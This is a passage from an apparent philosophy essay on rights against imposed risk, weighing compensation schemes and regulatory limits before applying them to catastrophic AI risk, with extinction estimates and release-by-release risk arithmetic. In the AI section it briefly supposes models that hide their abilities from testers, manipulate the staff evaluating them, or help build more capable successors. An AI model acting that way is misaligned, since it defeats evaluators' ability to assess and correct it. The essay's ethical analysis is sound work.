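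The figure of $14.2 million is the current one in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department has updated for studies that use 2025 as their base year. The plant would therefore owe:

$14,200,000 × 0.000001 = $14.20 to each neighbour a year

$14.20 × 1,000,000 = $14.2 million in total a year

A large industrial site could probably afford these payments. If the plant were a power station that produced seven million megawatt-hours a year, they would add about $2 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, or a fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Customers would probably pay much of this through their bills. The owners would save money if they could halve the risk for less than $7.1 million a year.

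Some plants would close because they could not earn an extra $14.2 million a year. This may be the right result, since a plant that can't pay for the deaths it causes may be doing more harm than good. But earnings don't always reflect benefits. A hospital incinerator might bring in no money and still be worth the danger.

The calculation depends heavily on the figure for a life. In 2012, the US figure was $9.1 million, and the department has raised it since then because prices and incomes have gone up. In Britain, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, used about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, which would give each neighbour only £1.65 a year. (COMAH is the set of regulations for sites where major accidents could happen.)

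Both figures may also measure the wrong thing. A person might pay only $14.20 to remove a risk she already faces but demand much more to let someone impose it on her. If she has a right against the risk, the second amount seems more relevant, because she should not have to buy her own safety.

The owners would also need to know how large the risk was. If the true risk could be ten times higher or lower than one in a million, the bill could be anywhere from $1.42 million to $142 million. If each payment cost $5 to process, the plant would spend another $5 million a year without making anyone safer.

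We also have to decide who is imposing the risk. Handfield and Pisciotta imagine a hang-glider about to land in a field. If nobody is walking there, he endangers no one. If a woman is walking there, we can say either that he puts her at risk or that she puts herself at risk by walking where people land. Similarly, if the plant had opened in empty countryside and a town of a million people had later grown up around it, its yearly bill would have risen from zero to $14.2 million, although its owners had changed nothing.

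Handfield and Pisciotta suggest counting only careless people as imposing risks. A careful plant would then owe nothing, but most of the right would disappear. It might be better to reduce the payment to people who moved in knowing about the danger and paid less for their homes because of it, since they have already received something for bearing the risk. This reduction would not apply to people who had no real choice about where to live, as may have been true of some who lived beside the tip in Istanbul.

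### Paying only after a death

Under the Natural Lottery Rule, the owners pay only if someone dies. If we again value a death at $14.2 million, they can expect to pay the same amount on average. But the bill will vary from year to year. If the deaths are independent, the chances are roughly:

| Deaths in a year | Chance | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | nothing |
| 1 | 37% | $14.2 million |
| 2 | 18% | $28.4 million |
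| 3 or more | 8% | $42.6 million or more |

A firm with healthy finances could cope with this. It would be different if the danger came from a single large accident. Suppose the plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an explosion that would kill 1,000 of its million neighbours, each of them equally likely to die. Each neighbour still faces a one-in-a-million risk, and the plant still causes one death a year on average. But in the year of the explosion the firm would owe $14.2 billion.

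If the firm had only $1 billion, it could pay for just 7 per cent of the harm. Before the accident, its promise to compensate the neighbours would be worth about $1 a year to each of them instead of $14.20. The firm would also have much less reason to prevent an explosion, because its expected bill would be $1 million a year while the expected harm would be $14.2 million.

Compulsory insurance would solve much of this problem. An insurer that promised to pay the full $14.2 billion would charge at least $14.2 million a year, plus its own costs, and could charge less for a safer plant. The firm would then pay roughly as much each year as under the Direct Payment Rule, without sending money to a million people. But the insurer would have to estimate the chance of an explosion, so the Natural Lottery Rule would lose the advantage of not requiring anyone to know it.

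Insurers may also refuse to cover the largest losses. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of nuclear power stations to buy insurance and, after a serious accident, to contribute to a common fund, but it limits the total they owe. Taxpayers or the victims bear any loss above that limit.

Deaths that nobody can trace to the plant create a different problem. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the average annual risk of death at about one in a hundred, so around 10,000 of the million neighbours die each year anyway. If the plant's pollution kills one more, it may be impossible to tell which death it caused. In practice, the firm would then pay nothing under the Natural Lottery Rule, even if it were rich and fully insured.

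Suppose the pollution causes a fatal cancer that would kill 100 of the neighbours a year without the plant and kills 101 with it. If the firm paid in proportion to the risk it added, as McCarthy's theory allows, each patient would receive about $140,600 ($14.2 million divided by 101). The one person the plant killed would get much too little, and the other 100 would get something for cancers the plant did not cause, but the firm would pay for all the harm it did.

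Handfield and Pisciotta propose another arrangement, the Hybrid Rule, which separates what people pay from what victims receive. They imagine ten drivers who each impose a 5 per cent risk of a $200 injury on each of the others. Each driver is liable for $10 for each of the nine people she endangers, but the money goes only to people who are injured, who receive the full $200. If the plant's owners paid $14.2 million a year into a similar fund, they could not avoid the cost by going bankrupt after an accident. The fund could also compensate people without proof of which of several plants had injured them. But like the roulette player's promise to pay, it could not compensate a person who was killed.

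### Limits that regulators already use

A threshold right would require no payment as long as each person's risk stayed low enough. Regulators already set such limits, and HSE says one way to justify them is to assume that people have "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection". If a risk is above the limit and nobody can reduce it, regulators then treat it as unacceptable "whatever the benefits".

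HSE itself combines this idea with comparing costs and benefits. It divides risks into those that are unacceptable, those that are tolerable if firms take proper precautions, and those that are broadly acceptable. US rules for rocket launches, in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* (an online edition of federal regulations), include a limit for each member of the public and a limit for the public as a whole. These were the figures in August 2026:

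| Limit | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers | a worker's chance of death in a year, above which the risk is normally unacceptable | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE, public | the same for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | anyone's chance of death in a year, below which HSE rarely asks for more | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| HSE, major accidents | the yearly chance of one accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |
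| US launches, individual | the chance that one launch kills or seriously injures a particular member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| US launches, collective | the average number of the public killed or seriously injured per launch | 0.0001 |

HSE treats its figures as guidelines, not rules. The plant's risk to each neighbour is a hundred times lower than HSE's limit for the public and at the boundary of what HSE considers broadly acceptable. If people have a right only against risks above one in 10,000, the plant infringes nobody's right, although it kills someone every year. It would reach the limit only if it killed 100 people a year.

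This problem of distributed risk is why regulators don't rely only on limits on the risk to each individual. HSE points out that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society won't accept. Its limit for major accidents would rule out the plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 1,000 people, because that chance is five times the maximum allowed. But the limit doesn't apply to a plant whose pollution kills people one at a time.

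The collective limit for rockets would apply to both. If 100 people each faced the maximum individual risk from a launch, the average number of casualties would be 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001, which is the collective limit. If a launch exposed a million people equally, each person's risk could be at most one in ten billion. The plant causes an average of one death a year, so if regulators treated a year of its operation like a single launch, its owners would have to make it 10,000 times safer.

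However, risk per year and risk per launch are not really comparable. Someone near a launch site who faced the maximum individual risk from 100 launches a year would have about a one-in-10,000 chance of death or serious injury each year, which is roughly HSE's limit for the public. Similarly, the plant's risk of one in a million a year becomes one in 25,000 over 40 years. Anyone who proposes a threshold right must therefore decide whether it applies to each act, each year or a whole lifetime.

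The rocket limits also show how a threshold can affect an industry. Since March 2026, the rule that contains these limits has covered all commercial launch licences issued by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA 2026). SpARC, a committee that advises the FAA on its launch rules, argues that the limits may be holding the industry back. Operators now have to count the risk to ships over a wider area, but the total risk they may impose has not increased, so they can launch on fewer days. The committee adds that strict limits on flying over land lead operators to send rockets over the same areas of ocean, where they endanger ships instead.

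The FAA suggested to the committee that each launch could have a risk limit based on how much the rocket can carry, within a yearly "budget" of risk for the whole industry. The budget would depend on how valuable the industry is to the country. Some members were interested, but the committee did not agree on any approach. Such a limit would no longer work like a threshold right, because the public would lose protection whenever the industry became more valuable.

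HSE expects firms to spend money on safety even when risks are below its upper limits. Under its withdrawn guidance for major-accident sites, a firm had to take a reasonable precaution unless the cost was "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The guidance mentioned a suggestion that firms might have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit when the risk to individuals was near the limit. Suppose a precaution would halve deaths at the plant, a benefit worth $7.1 million a year on the US figure. With a factor of ten, the owners might have to spend up to $71 million a year. But each neighbour's risk is only one in a million, so the owners would not usually have to do more than follow good practice and consider cheap, obvious improvements.

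Requiring firms to spend several times the value of the lives they save is similar to Thomson and McCarthy's idea that the good an infringement does must *sufficiently* outweigh the burden on the right-holder. If only the total mattered, firms would have to spend at most $7.1 million to save lives valued at $7.1 million. Requiring them to spend more gives extra weight to the people at risk.

Britain may soon give people exposed to risk less protection. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing the test of gross disproportion with one based on what is proportionate. The response to the UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026) includes a promise to set up an expert panel on how the nuclear industry and its regulators should interpret HSE's framework. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review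 and Nuclear Site Licensing*, the nuclear regulator planned to publish new safety principles in December 2026.

### Which activities would have to stop

If everyone exposed to a risk had a veto, almost any activity that endangers a large population would have to stop, including driving and running power stations, airports and chemical works near towns. Owners would lose their profits, and workers, customers and the many neighbours who wanted these sites to stay open would lose too. Small workshops might survive because their owners could ask everyone affected for consent.

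Many small businesses would find the Direct Payment Rule harder to comply with than the plant would. Suppose a bakery's ovens expose each of 10,000 people to a one-in-a-billion chance of death a year. The baker owes each of them 1.4 cents, or $142 in total, but would spend far more than that on finding and paying them. It would be absurd to close the bakery for this reason. She could pay $142 into a common fund or promise to compensate anyone who was injured.

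Few activities would have to stop under the Natural Lottery Rule if firms didn't need to have money ready to pay for the harm they might cause. With that requirement, a business would have to close if it could neither pay for its worst possible accident nor find an insurer. The requirement would affect a small firm that stored explosives beside a housing estate more than a large firm whose ordinary pollution was expected to cause the same number of deaths.

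A right against only those risks above HSE's upper limits would stop very little. HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite". Around 2000, even in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), workers' average risk of death was one in 12,984 a year, far below the limit of one in 1,000. The average person in Great Britain had a one-in-1.51-million chance a year of being killed by gas.

However, some people can face a much higher risk than the average. HSE was still concerned about gas because some landlords saved money by not having heaters checked, which put their tenants in greater danger than everyone else. Oberdiek's requirement to describe each risk in its gravest form would also mean judging these landlords by the risk to their own tenants. Some might then breach the threshold, but they could keep renting out homes if they paid for a safety check.

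A lower threshold, such as Smith's illustrative figure of one in 500,000, would be much more demanding. As a yearly limit, it would be below the average risk of death in the British service sector, where one worker in 388,565 died in 1999–2000. Most of these employers could say that their staff had agreed to the risk by taking the job. The plant's owners could not say this about the plant's neighbours, but the plant's yearly risk would be half the limit.

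Smith's own theory would treat plants differently according to how they kill people. Suppose a plant releases a pollutant that is known to kill about one neighbour a year even when everything works properly. These deaths need no special explanation, so on his view the plant probably infringes the right of everyone who breathes the pollutant. Its owners would have to remove the pollutant, find a weighty justification or close. Suppose another plant kills people only if several well-tested safety systems fail at once. An explosion there would need a special explanation, so this plant may infringe no right, even if it also causes an average of one death a year. This result is attractive if we see the second plant as careful and the first as indifferent, but the second plant's neighbours may not see why their lives need less protection.

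### Whether the cost refutes the right

Critics can argue that if a right would close every power station, and we are sure that some may stay open, then people don't have that right. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) argues that theories with a threshold and theories that require compensation both face serious practical problems, and that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold should be.

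The argument succeeds against an absolute right that only consent can waive, because no sensible theory would let one person in a million close a plant that everyone else wants. The argument is much weaker against a right that requires payment, because a large plant could pay $14.2 million a year and keep operating. If a payment is too small to be worth collecting, courts have a reason not to enforce the right, just as they wouldn't hear a case about a stolen paper clip, but the right may still exist.

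Defenders of the right can also reply that the neighbours already bear these costs. The plant kills one person a year. If that death is valued at $14.2 million, the neighbours bear an uncompensated cost of $14.2 million a year, and the plant's products are cheaper as a result. Making the owners pay would shift that cost to them and their customers. A firm that can't afford to pay is relying on its neighbours to bear part of its costs for nothing.

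This reply is good but incomplete. Estimating risks, tracing people and processing payments would cost money that nobody spends now, which is a reason to prefer insurance or a common fund to a million small payments. The reply also leaves out what the neighbours gain. HSE estimates that electricity carries a risk of death of about one in a million a year, the same as the plant, but notes that it saves many more lives than it takes by providing light, heat and power for medical equipment. If the neighbours are safer overall because the plant exists, it is less clear that its owners owe them anything for the risk. But the neighbours already pay for their electricity, so the owners can't easily claim that it also compensates them for the risk.

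Risks that people impose on one another may largely cancel out. If a million people all drove equally often and equally well, each would owe the others about as much compensation as they owed her, so there would be no point in paying it. The plant's risks don't cancel out in this way if it sells its power to a distant city, because only the people living near it bear the danger.

Even so, the neighbours' bearing an unpaid cost does not prove that they have a right against it. An economist who didn't believe in rights could also want the owners to pay $14.2 million a year, so that they had a reason to make the plant safer. For that purpose, a tax paid to the national government would work just as well as payments to the neighbours. But if the neighbours have a right against the risk, the owners owe the money to them in particular, and the government can't settle the debt by spending the money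 on something else.

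## Whether catastrophic AI risk breaches a constraint before any harm

Some people who build artificial intelligence think it could kill everyone on Earth. If there is any real chance of this, their companies are exposing eight billion people to a risk that may never lead to harm, much as the roulette player exposed the sleeper. Like the owners of a power station, the companies offer something useful and can't remove the danger entirely. But people couldn't move away from this danger, and if it killed everyone, there would be no one left to compensate.

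*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver. A passenger is riding with two family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing all four of them. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström was writing in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release its AI model GPT-5. He points out that OpenAI was risking far more lives than the driver, didn't know the odds, and had asked hardly any of the people it might kill. However, GPT-5 could also bring much greater benefits than a few people saving five minutes.

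OpenAI released GPT-5 and then more capable models, and no catastrophe followed. If those releases carried any chance of extinction, they imposed a pure risk on everyone who never heard of the danger.

### Estimates of the danger

Häggström's argument starts from the premise that people could soon build machines far better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. He adds that these machines may pursue their own goals at our expense unless developers solve the alignment problem, which is how to give such machines goals that fit human ones. In 2025, he judged the risk of extinction to be well into double-digit percentages.

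Other estimates are lower. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent. He was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, and he thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he discussed a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone. He remained less confident of disaster than they were, but he wanted governments to be more cautious.

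Catastrophic AI risk drew wide attention in September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, backed the warning. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said the risk from current models was low, but he worried that AI systems might help to build ever more capable successors.

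Many people distrust such figures. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on the subject and argue that numerical estimates make speculation look more precise than it is. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) mentions critics who think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour them. The estimates are personal judgements, so it is better to ask what would follow from a risk of a given size than to rely on any one estimate.

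### Three risks to eight billion people

Suppose a company could impose one of the following risks on a world of eight billion people:

| | 1% chance of extinction | 1% chance that 80,000 random people die | One-in-a-million chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| Chance that anyone dies | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
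| Expected deaths | 80 million | 800 | 8,000 |

If people have claims only against harm, the company infringes no claim as long as nobody dies. This is odd when the risk is extinction, because the company would then infringe people's claims only if no one survived to complain. Thomson could still condemn the act, as she condemns Russian roulette. But a finished AI system may already have harmless goals without anyone knowing it, and her measure of risk then faces the same problem as it does when someone has already spun the revolver.

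On McCarthy's view, the company infringes eight billion rights in each case, and the cases differ in how much good it would take to justify doing so. Steigleder would require consent or a special reason even for the one-in-a-million risk, because he thinks people are generally not free to impose a risk of catastrophe, however small. For Smith, the percentages matter less than whether a catastrophe would need a special explanation. It would need one if engineers knew how to control an AI system and several tested safeguards had to fail together, but probably not if nobody knew how to tell what a powerful system was aiming at.

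The theories that give numerical answers disagree about which risks are worse:

| | 1% chance of extinction | 1% chance of 80,000 deaths | One-in-a-million chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right against risks of death above 1 in 10,000 | infringes everyone's right | infringes nobody's | infringes nobody's |
| Ban on acts with more than a 10% chance of killing an innocent person | allows it | allows it | allows it |
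| Strongest ex ante complaint, as a fraction of a death | 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 |
| Strongest ex post complaint, discounted by the chance that anyone has it | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The ban on killing gives the least believable result. It depends only on whether the act will kill an innocent person, so a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone counts the same as a 1 per cent chance of killing one pedestrian. Lazar's method avoids this by multiplying the risk by the number of people exposed. If killing one person is permissible only to save at least 20, imposing a 1 per cent chance of extinction would require a benefit of at least 0.01 × 8 billion × 20 = 1.6 billion lives.

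The two kinds of contractualist rank the smaller risks in opposite orders. On the ex ante view, the one-in-a-million chance of extinction is ten times worse than the 1 per cent chance of 80,000 deaths, since it gives each person ten times the chance of dying. On the ex post view, it is one ten-thousandth as bad, because it is much less likely that anyone will die. But the 1 per cent chance of extinction is at least as bad as either of the others on both views, and would need a very large benefit to justify it.

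### Why spreading the risk doesn't help

A threshold right didn't protect the people along McCarthy's polluted river, because different people would be poisoned in different outcomes and so nobody's risk was high. Extinction would kill everyone in the same outcome, so each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is a 1 per cent risk to each person however many people there are, so a company can't bring it below the threshold by spreading it over more people.

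A right against high risk is therefore well suited to extinction, but it does badly with catastrophes that are only slightly smaller. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that 79 million people, chosen at random, will die. Each person's risk is:

0.01 × 79 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.000099

Each person's risk is just under one in 10,000, so the company would infringe nobody's right, although 790,000 people would die on average. A small enough chance of extinction would also infringe nobody's right, however many people are alive. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction equals the US limit on the risk that a rocket launch may impose on any one member of the public, but its 8,000 expected deaths are 80 million times the limit for the public as a whole.

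Häggström takes those 8,000 deaths very seriously but doesn't think the calculation alone proves that the risk is impermissible. Philosophers disagree about how to handle tiny chances of enormous losses, and we clearly have to ignore some of those chances. Anyone who crosses a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914.

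Including future generations would make the numbers much larger. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 people could yet live on Earth, which turns a one-in-a-million chance of extinction into ten billion expected deaths. But people who never exist can't have a claim against being prevented from existing. A right against risk therefore explains at most why endangering humanity wrongs people alive now. It doesn't cover the loss of future generations, which many people consider the worst thing about extinction. Häggström thinks it is unnecessary to argue about the distant future when the danger is to people who are already alive.

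### Paying for a risk of extinction

McCarthy's preferred way of compensating people for risk, the Natural Lottery Rule, fails when the risk is extinction. The promise of full compensation would be worthless from the start, because the company would owe the money after the extinction, when there would be no company or insurer to pay it, no court to enforce payment and no victim's family to receive it.

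The Direct Payment Rule would at least put money in people's hands while they were alive to spend it. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, a 1 per cent chance of extinction would cost:

$14,200,000 × 0.01 = $142,000 for each person

$142,000 × 8 billion ≈ $1.1 quadrillion in total

That is roughly ten times the world's annual output. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. If Anthropic divided that sum equally among everyone on Earth, each person would receive $187.50. At the same value per life, this would compensate them for a risk of about one in 76,000.

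However, we can't extend the value of a statistical life this far. It applies to very small risks, and someone who would pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death may be unable to pay $142,000 to avoid a one-in-100 chance. She might demand far more than $142,000 to accept the larger risk. The figure also reflects American incomes. Using a lower value for people in poorer countries would make it cheaper to endanger them, though their lives matter just as much.

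Extinction is also worse for each person than the kind of death the figure is based on. Someone who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects her children to survive her and perhaps to inherit the money. In an extinction, everyone she cares about would die too. A company also couldn't pay $1.1 quadrillion, because the world doesn't have enough goods for that money to buy.

So the calculation shows that money is the wrong remedy for the risk, rather than giving a fair price for it. Imposing a 1 per cent chance of extinction could be permissible only because people agreed to it or because it does enough good, not because the company can pay for it.

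### Taking the same risk at every release

We could ask what risk people would accept instead of what they would charge. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson introduced the "Faust parameter", the highest chance of an existential catastrophe that someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2 per cent. His separate estimate of the actual danger was also about 2 per cent.

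Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the chance of extinction that someone would accept from continued AI development. He doesn't state his own, except to say that it is far above 10^−30 and far below the current risk. He also warns against applying the figure separately to each new model. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem to be acceptable for GPT-6, for GPT-7 and for every model that another company releases. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of 35 releases causes extinction is:

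1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 0.507

After 34 releases the chance is still just under half, at 49.7 per cent. To keep the total risk from all 35 to 2 per cent, each release could carry a risk of at most about one in 1,700.

The same difficulty arises in the case of the two skiers, where shots that were permissible individually exceeded the limit together. It is worse with AI because several companies contribute to the total risk. A company that releases one model a year might stay within any reasonable limit, but only if we ignore its competitors.

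However, the risks may not be independent. Suppose every model relies on the same safety method, and there is a 2 per cent chance that this method fails on all of them and causes extinction. We would then learn from the first release whether the method works, and 34 more would add no danger. But newer models are more capable, so a method that worked on one may not work on the next. The total risk could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 51 per cent, or higher if the risk per release rises. We can't use Aaronson's parameter to decide which releases are acceptable, because it describes a single bargain in which humanity gets all the answers, and no one model provides them.

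### When nobody knows the probability

A company might object that nobody has shown the risk to be 2 per cent, or any other figure, so there is nothing for a right against risk to apply to. Häggström discusses an earlier case of this kind, in which physicists wondered before the first nuclear test in 1945 whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but their report recommended further work. The test went ahead, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. The physicists therefore put nobody at risk of extinction if risk depends on the facts, but they took a small chance with everyone's life if it depends on the evidence at the time.

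Not knowing the odds doesn't usually excuse putting others at risk. If the roulette player didn't know how many bullets the revolver held, he could hardly defend himself by saying that the probability was unknown. Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that they haven't done so. Their tests can't cover every situation in which a model will be used, and a clever enough model might hide its abilities from testers.

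But we can't expect developers to disprove every disaster that someone can imagine. Before asking them for proof, we need some reason to think the danger is real. Bareis and colleagues found that much of the academic literature assumes that AI will keep growing more capable. They suggest studying the conditions that a catastrophe would require, such as who controls the chips, the money and the infrastructure. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, and we can reasonably doubt an estimate while still giving it some weight.

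Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent within a decade is correct, and otherwise sees no danger. Her estimate of the risk is then 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or one in 1,000 over ten years. That is about one in 10,000 a year, which is the HSE's limit for members of the public. She would have to be more than 99 per cent confident that Hubinger's figure is wrong to put the risk well below that limit.

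Aaronson would place the burden of proof differently. He asked in 2023 whether curiosity shouldn't outweigh fear until AI did 0.001 per cent of the harm we accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He also worried about false alarms, and compared critics of AI to activists who opposed nuclear power and so, in his view, made the world more dependent on fossil fuels. The comparison shows that caution can do harm. But the harm AI has done so far is poor evidence about the risk of extinction, which can happen only once. People could count toaster fires and improve the wiring, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction.

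### Harm through the acts of an AI or a stranger

If an AI system killed people, no employee of the company that developed it would have killed them directly. The system might have acted against its developer's wishes, or someone might have used it to make a weapon. In Thomson's example, a neighbour remarks on the heat and an angry man then shoots the postman. It seems wrong to blame the remark for what the man chose to do. An AI developer could similarly argue that it merely made a tool.

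This argument is more persuasive when a person misuses the tool. A shop that sells kitchen knives knows that a customer may stab someone, but it doesn't infringe the victim's right, partly because the customer is responsible for the stabbing. But there are limits to what people may hand over. Someone who gives a loaded gun to a man he knows is violent endangers the man's family, even though any shot would be the man's own act. Similarly, it matters how much an AI system would help someone build a weapon, and how easily the company could have prevented it.

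If the AI itself causes the harm, it is harder to shift responsibility away from the company. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park doesn't escape blame because the dog did the biting. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) describe the "responsibility gaps" that can arise because developers can't fully predict what their systems will do. That might excuse a developer for one surprising act, but it is a much weaker excuse for releasing a system known to be unpredictable, since the unpredictability is part of the risk. If AI systems were responsible agents, they might share the blame, but people would still have been safer if nobody had built them.

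Aaronson expects AI to be involved somehow in any catastrophe from now on, because it will be part of everything people do, but he doesn't expect it to be the only cause. If AI made a war slightly more likely, for example, the governments that fought it would bear most of the responsibility. Developers would bear some too, but only for the risk they added.

### If rivals would go on regardless

Many people in the industry also argue that stopping would achieve nothing, because if one company closed, the others would carry on and everyone would face the same danger or a greater one. Some defend Anthropic this way, arguing that a cautious company at the front of the race can do safety research, set good standards and push for regulation.

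Suppose the remaining companies would have a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction if the cautious company closed. If it keeps developing AI, the total risk falls to 9 per cent, but its own systems account for 3 of those 9 percentage points. The company then makes everyone safer overall while exposing them to a 3 per cent risk that it creates.

An ex ante contractualist would probably allow this, since nobody's prospects are worse. Those who believe in a constraint may object that one person's wrongdoing doesn't permit others to join in. If several people are planning to murder Bob, it's still wrong for someone else to try to murder him by a method less likely to succeed. It may also be possible to harm someone by causing what would have happened anyway, as in the case of the two fires that merged and burned down a house.

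But the company in this example isn't trying to kill anybody, and it reduces the total danger to the people it endangers. In that respect it is more like a surgeon who performs a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die. Most deontologists forbid killing one person to save five others, which sacrifices one person for other people's benefit. Judged before anyone knows the outcome, the company sacrifices nobody for anyone else, because it lowers each person's total risk by one percentage point.

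The comparison with surgery only partly supports the company. A surgeon may operate without consent on an unconscious patient if there is no time to wait, but operating on a conscious patient who refuses wrongs him, even if it would improve his chances. Most people are able to accept or refuse the risk from AI, and the companies haven't asked them.

The company's figures are also open to doubt, because its managers have a great deal of money at stake and decide for themselves whether their company makes the world safer. Their rivals can use the same argument. Häggström recounts that the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, an earlier AI company now owned by Google, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI then distrusted OpenAI. Each new company could say that it was safer than those before it, yet together they sped up the race. Häggström compares the argument that "someone else will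 do it" to always choosing the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. He accepts that this reasoning helps explain what the companies do but denies that it excuses them.

Closing a company might also make a difference. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon's resignation post received more than 100 million views within days. If one researcher's departure attracted that much attention, a leading company that gave up its profits for fear of killing everyone might persuade governments to act. Someone who treats the race as inevitable can also excuse almost anything, just as a general who is sure that war will come may think it hardly matters if he starts it.

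The argument from rivals works best for a company that lowers the total risk, can give outsiders evidence of this, and would stop if the others did. Axios reports that the leading companies were pressing ahead while practically begging for regulation or a global pause. If rivals are a company's only excuse, it ought at least to support rules that would bind every company, and it would lose that excuse as soon as such rules took effect.

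### What people might gain

People might gain a great deal from AI, whereas the sleeper gains nothing from Russian roulette. AI could even save more lives than its risks would take on average. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI that made everyone 10 per cent less likely to die in any given year would save about six million lives annually. In a little over 13 years, it would save 80 million lives, which is the expected number of deaths from a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

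Lazar's method seemed to require a benefit of 1.6 billion lives, equivalent to preventing every death in the world for more than 25 years. But that requirement came from a rule about killing some people to save others. When the same person bears the risk and receives the benefit, it may be enough that she gains more than she loses, as with a patient who chooses a dangerous operation.

But the benefits would not be equal. Someone of 80 might have a one-in-20 chance of dying each year. If AI reduced that by 10 per cent, it would take about two years to offset a 1 per cent chance of extinction. A child of ten might have a one-in-10,000 chance of dying each year. Over 13 years, the same reduction would lower her risk of death by about 0.013 percentage points, compared with the one percentage point added by the extinction risk. She would also lose many more years of life in an extinction. She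 might gain as much as the 80-year-old in old age, but only if she lived that long and the benefits lasted. On an ex ante view, the child has a strong complaint even if AI would save lives overall. Hansson's test also supports her complaint, since it requires that an exchange of risks benefit each person exposed.

Other benefits are even harder to weigh against a person's life. Aaronson would risk a great deal to learn the answers to deep questions, but some people would not care to know them. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical essay, argues that some people at AI companies may be willing to risk human extinction for a future in which huge numbers of AI systems live blissful lives. Even if such a future were valuable, it would not benefit the people who died.

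A benefit also justifies a risk only if people can't get it more safely. The taxi driver can't appeal to the importance of reaching the hospital if he could wait five minutes for the bridge to come down. If researchers could make AI much safer by taking another ten years, the right comparison is between having its benefits now and having them in ten years. Some people would die during the delay from diseases that AI could have cured. But anyone who accepts a constraint against endangering people will give those deaths less weight than deaths in an extinction caused by the company's own product.

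### Which step puts people at risk

Even if developing AI breaches a constraint, it isn't obvious when. The breach could come when researchers publish an idea, when engineers train a model, when staff test it or use it in their work, or when the company releases it to the public. Nobody thinks that making a revolver is as bad as pulling the trigger. But AI is dangerous partly because, unlike a gun, it may act without anyone telling it to.

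Companies usually treat release as the dangerous step and do most of their safety tests before it. Häggström objects that testing isn't safe either, because it exposes the testers to the model. A model that was dangerously good at manipulating people might manipulate the staff testing it for that ability. Ideally the company would establish that the model lacked the ability before anyone tested it, but this is impossible if tests are the only way to find out.

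Hubinger's concern also applies before a model is released. If the danger comes from AI systems that help to build more powerful ones, most of it could arise inside the company, before the public sees the new model. It might then be permissible to release today's models but not to use them to develop their successors. A law that regulated only public releases would not cover the more dangerous activity.

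The conclusion that every earlier step infringes a right would be too strict. A published idea can lead to disaster only after many other people have made their own decisions, and most ideas never do. A constraint that forbade all testing would also prevent researchers from learning how to make AI safe. It seems more reasonable to judge a step by how much danger it adds and how easily people could still stop afterwards. Training a model on computers that the company can switch off adds less danger than connecting it to the internet.

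A company can't defend its whole AI programme by showing that each step is safe, just as Tenenbaum's office worker can't defend bringing his dog in every day by showing that each trip is safe. If a company plans to build ever more powerful systems until they surpass human beings, it is already carrying out that plan when it trains a fairly harmless one. Whether this exposes anyone to risk depends on how likely the company is to stop in time. A company with clear conditions for stopping, and a record of keeping to them under commercial pressure, has a better defence than one that promises to decide later.

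### Individual and democratic consent

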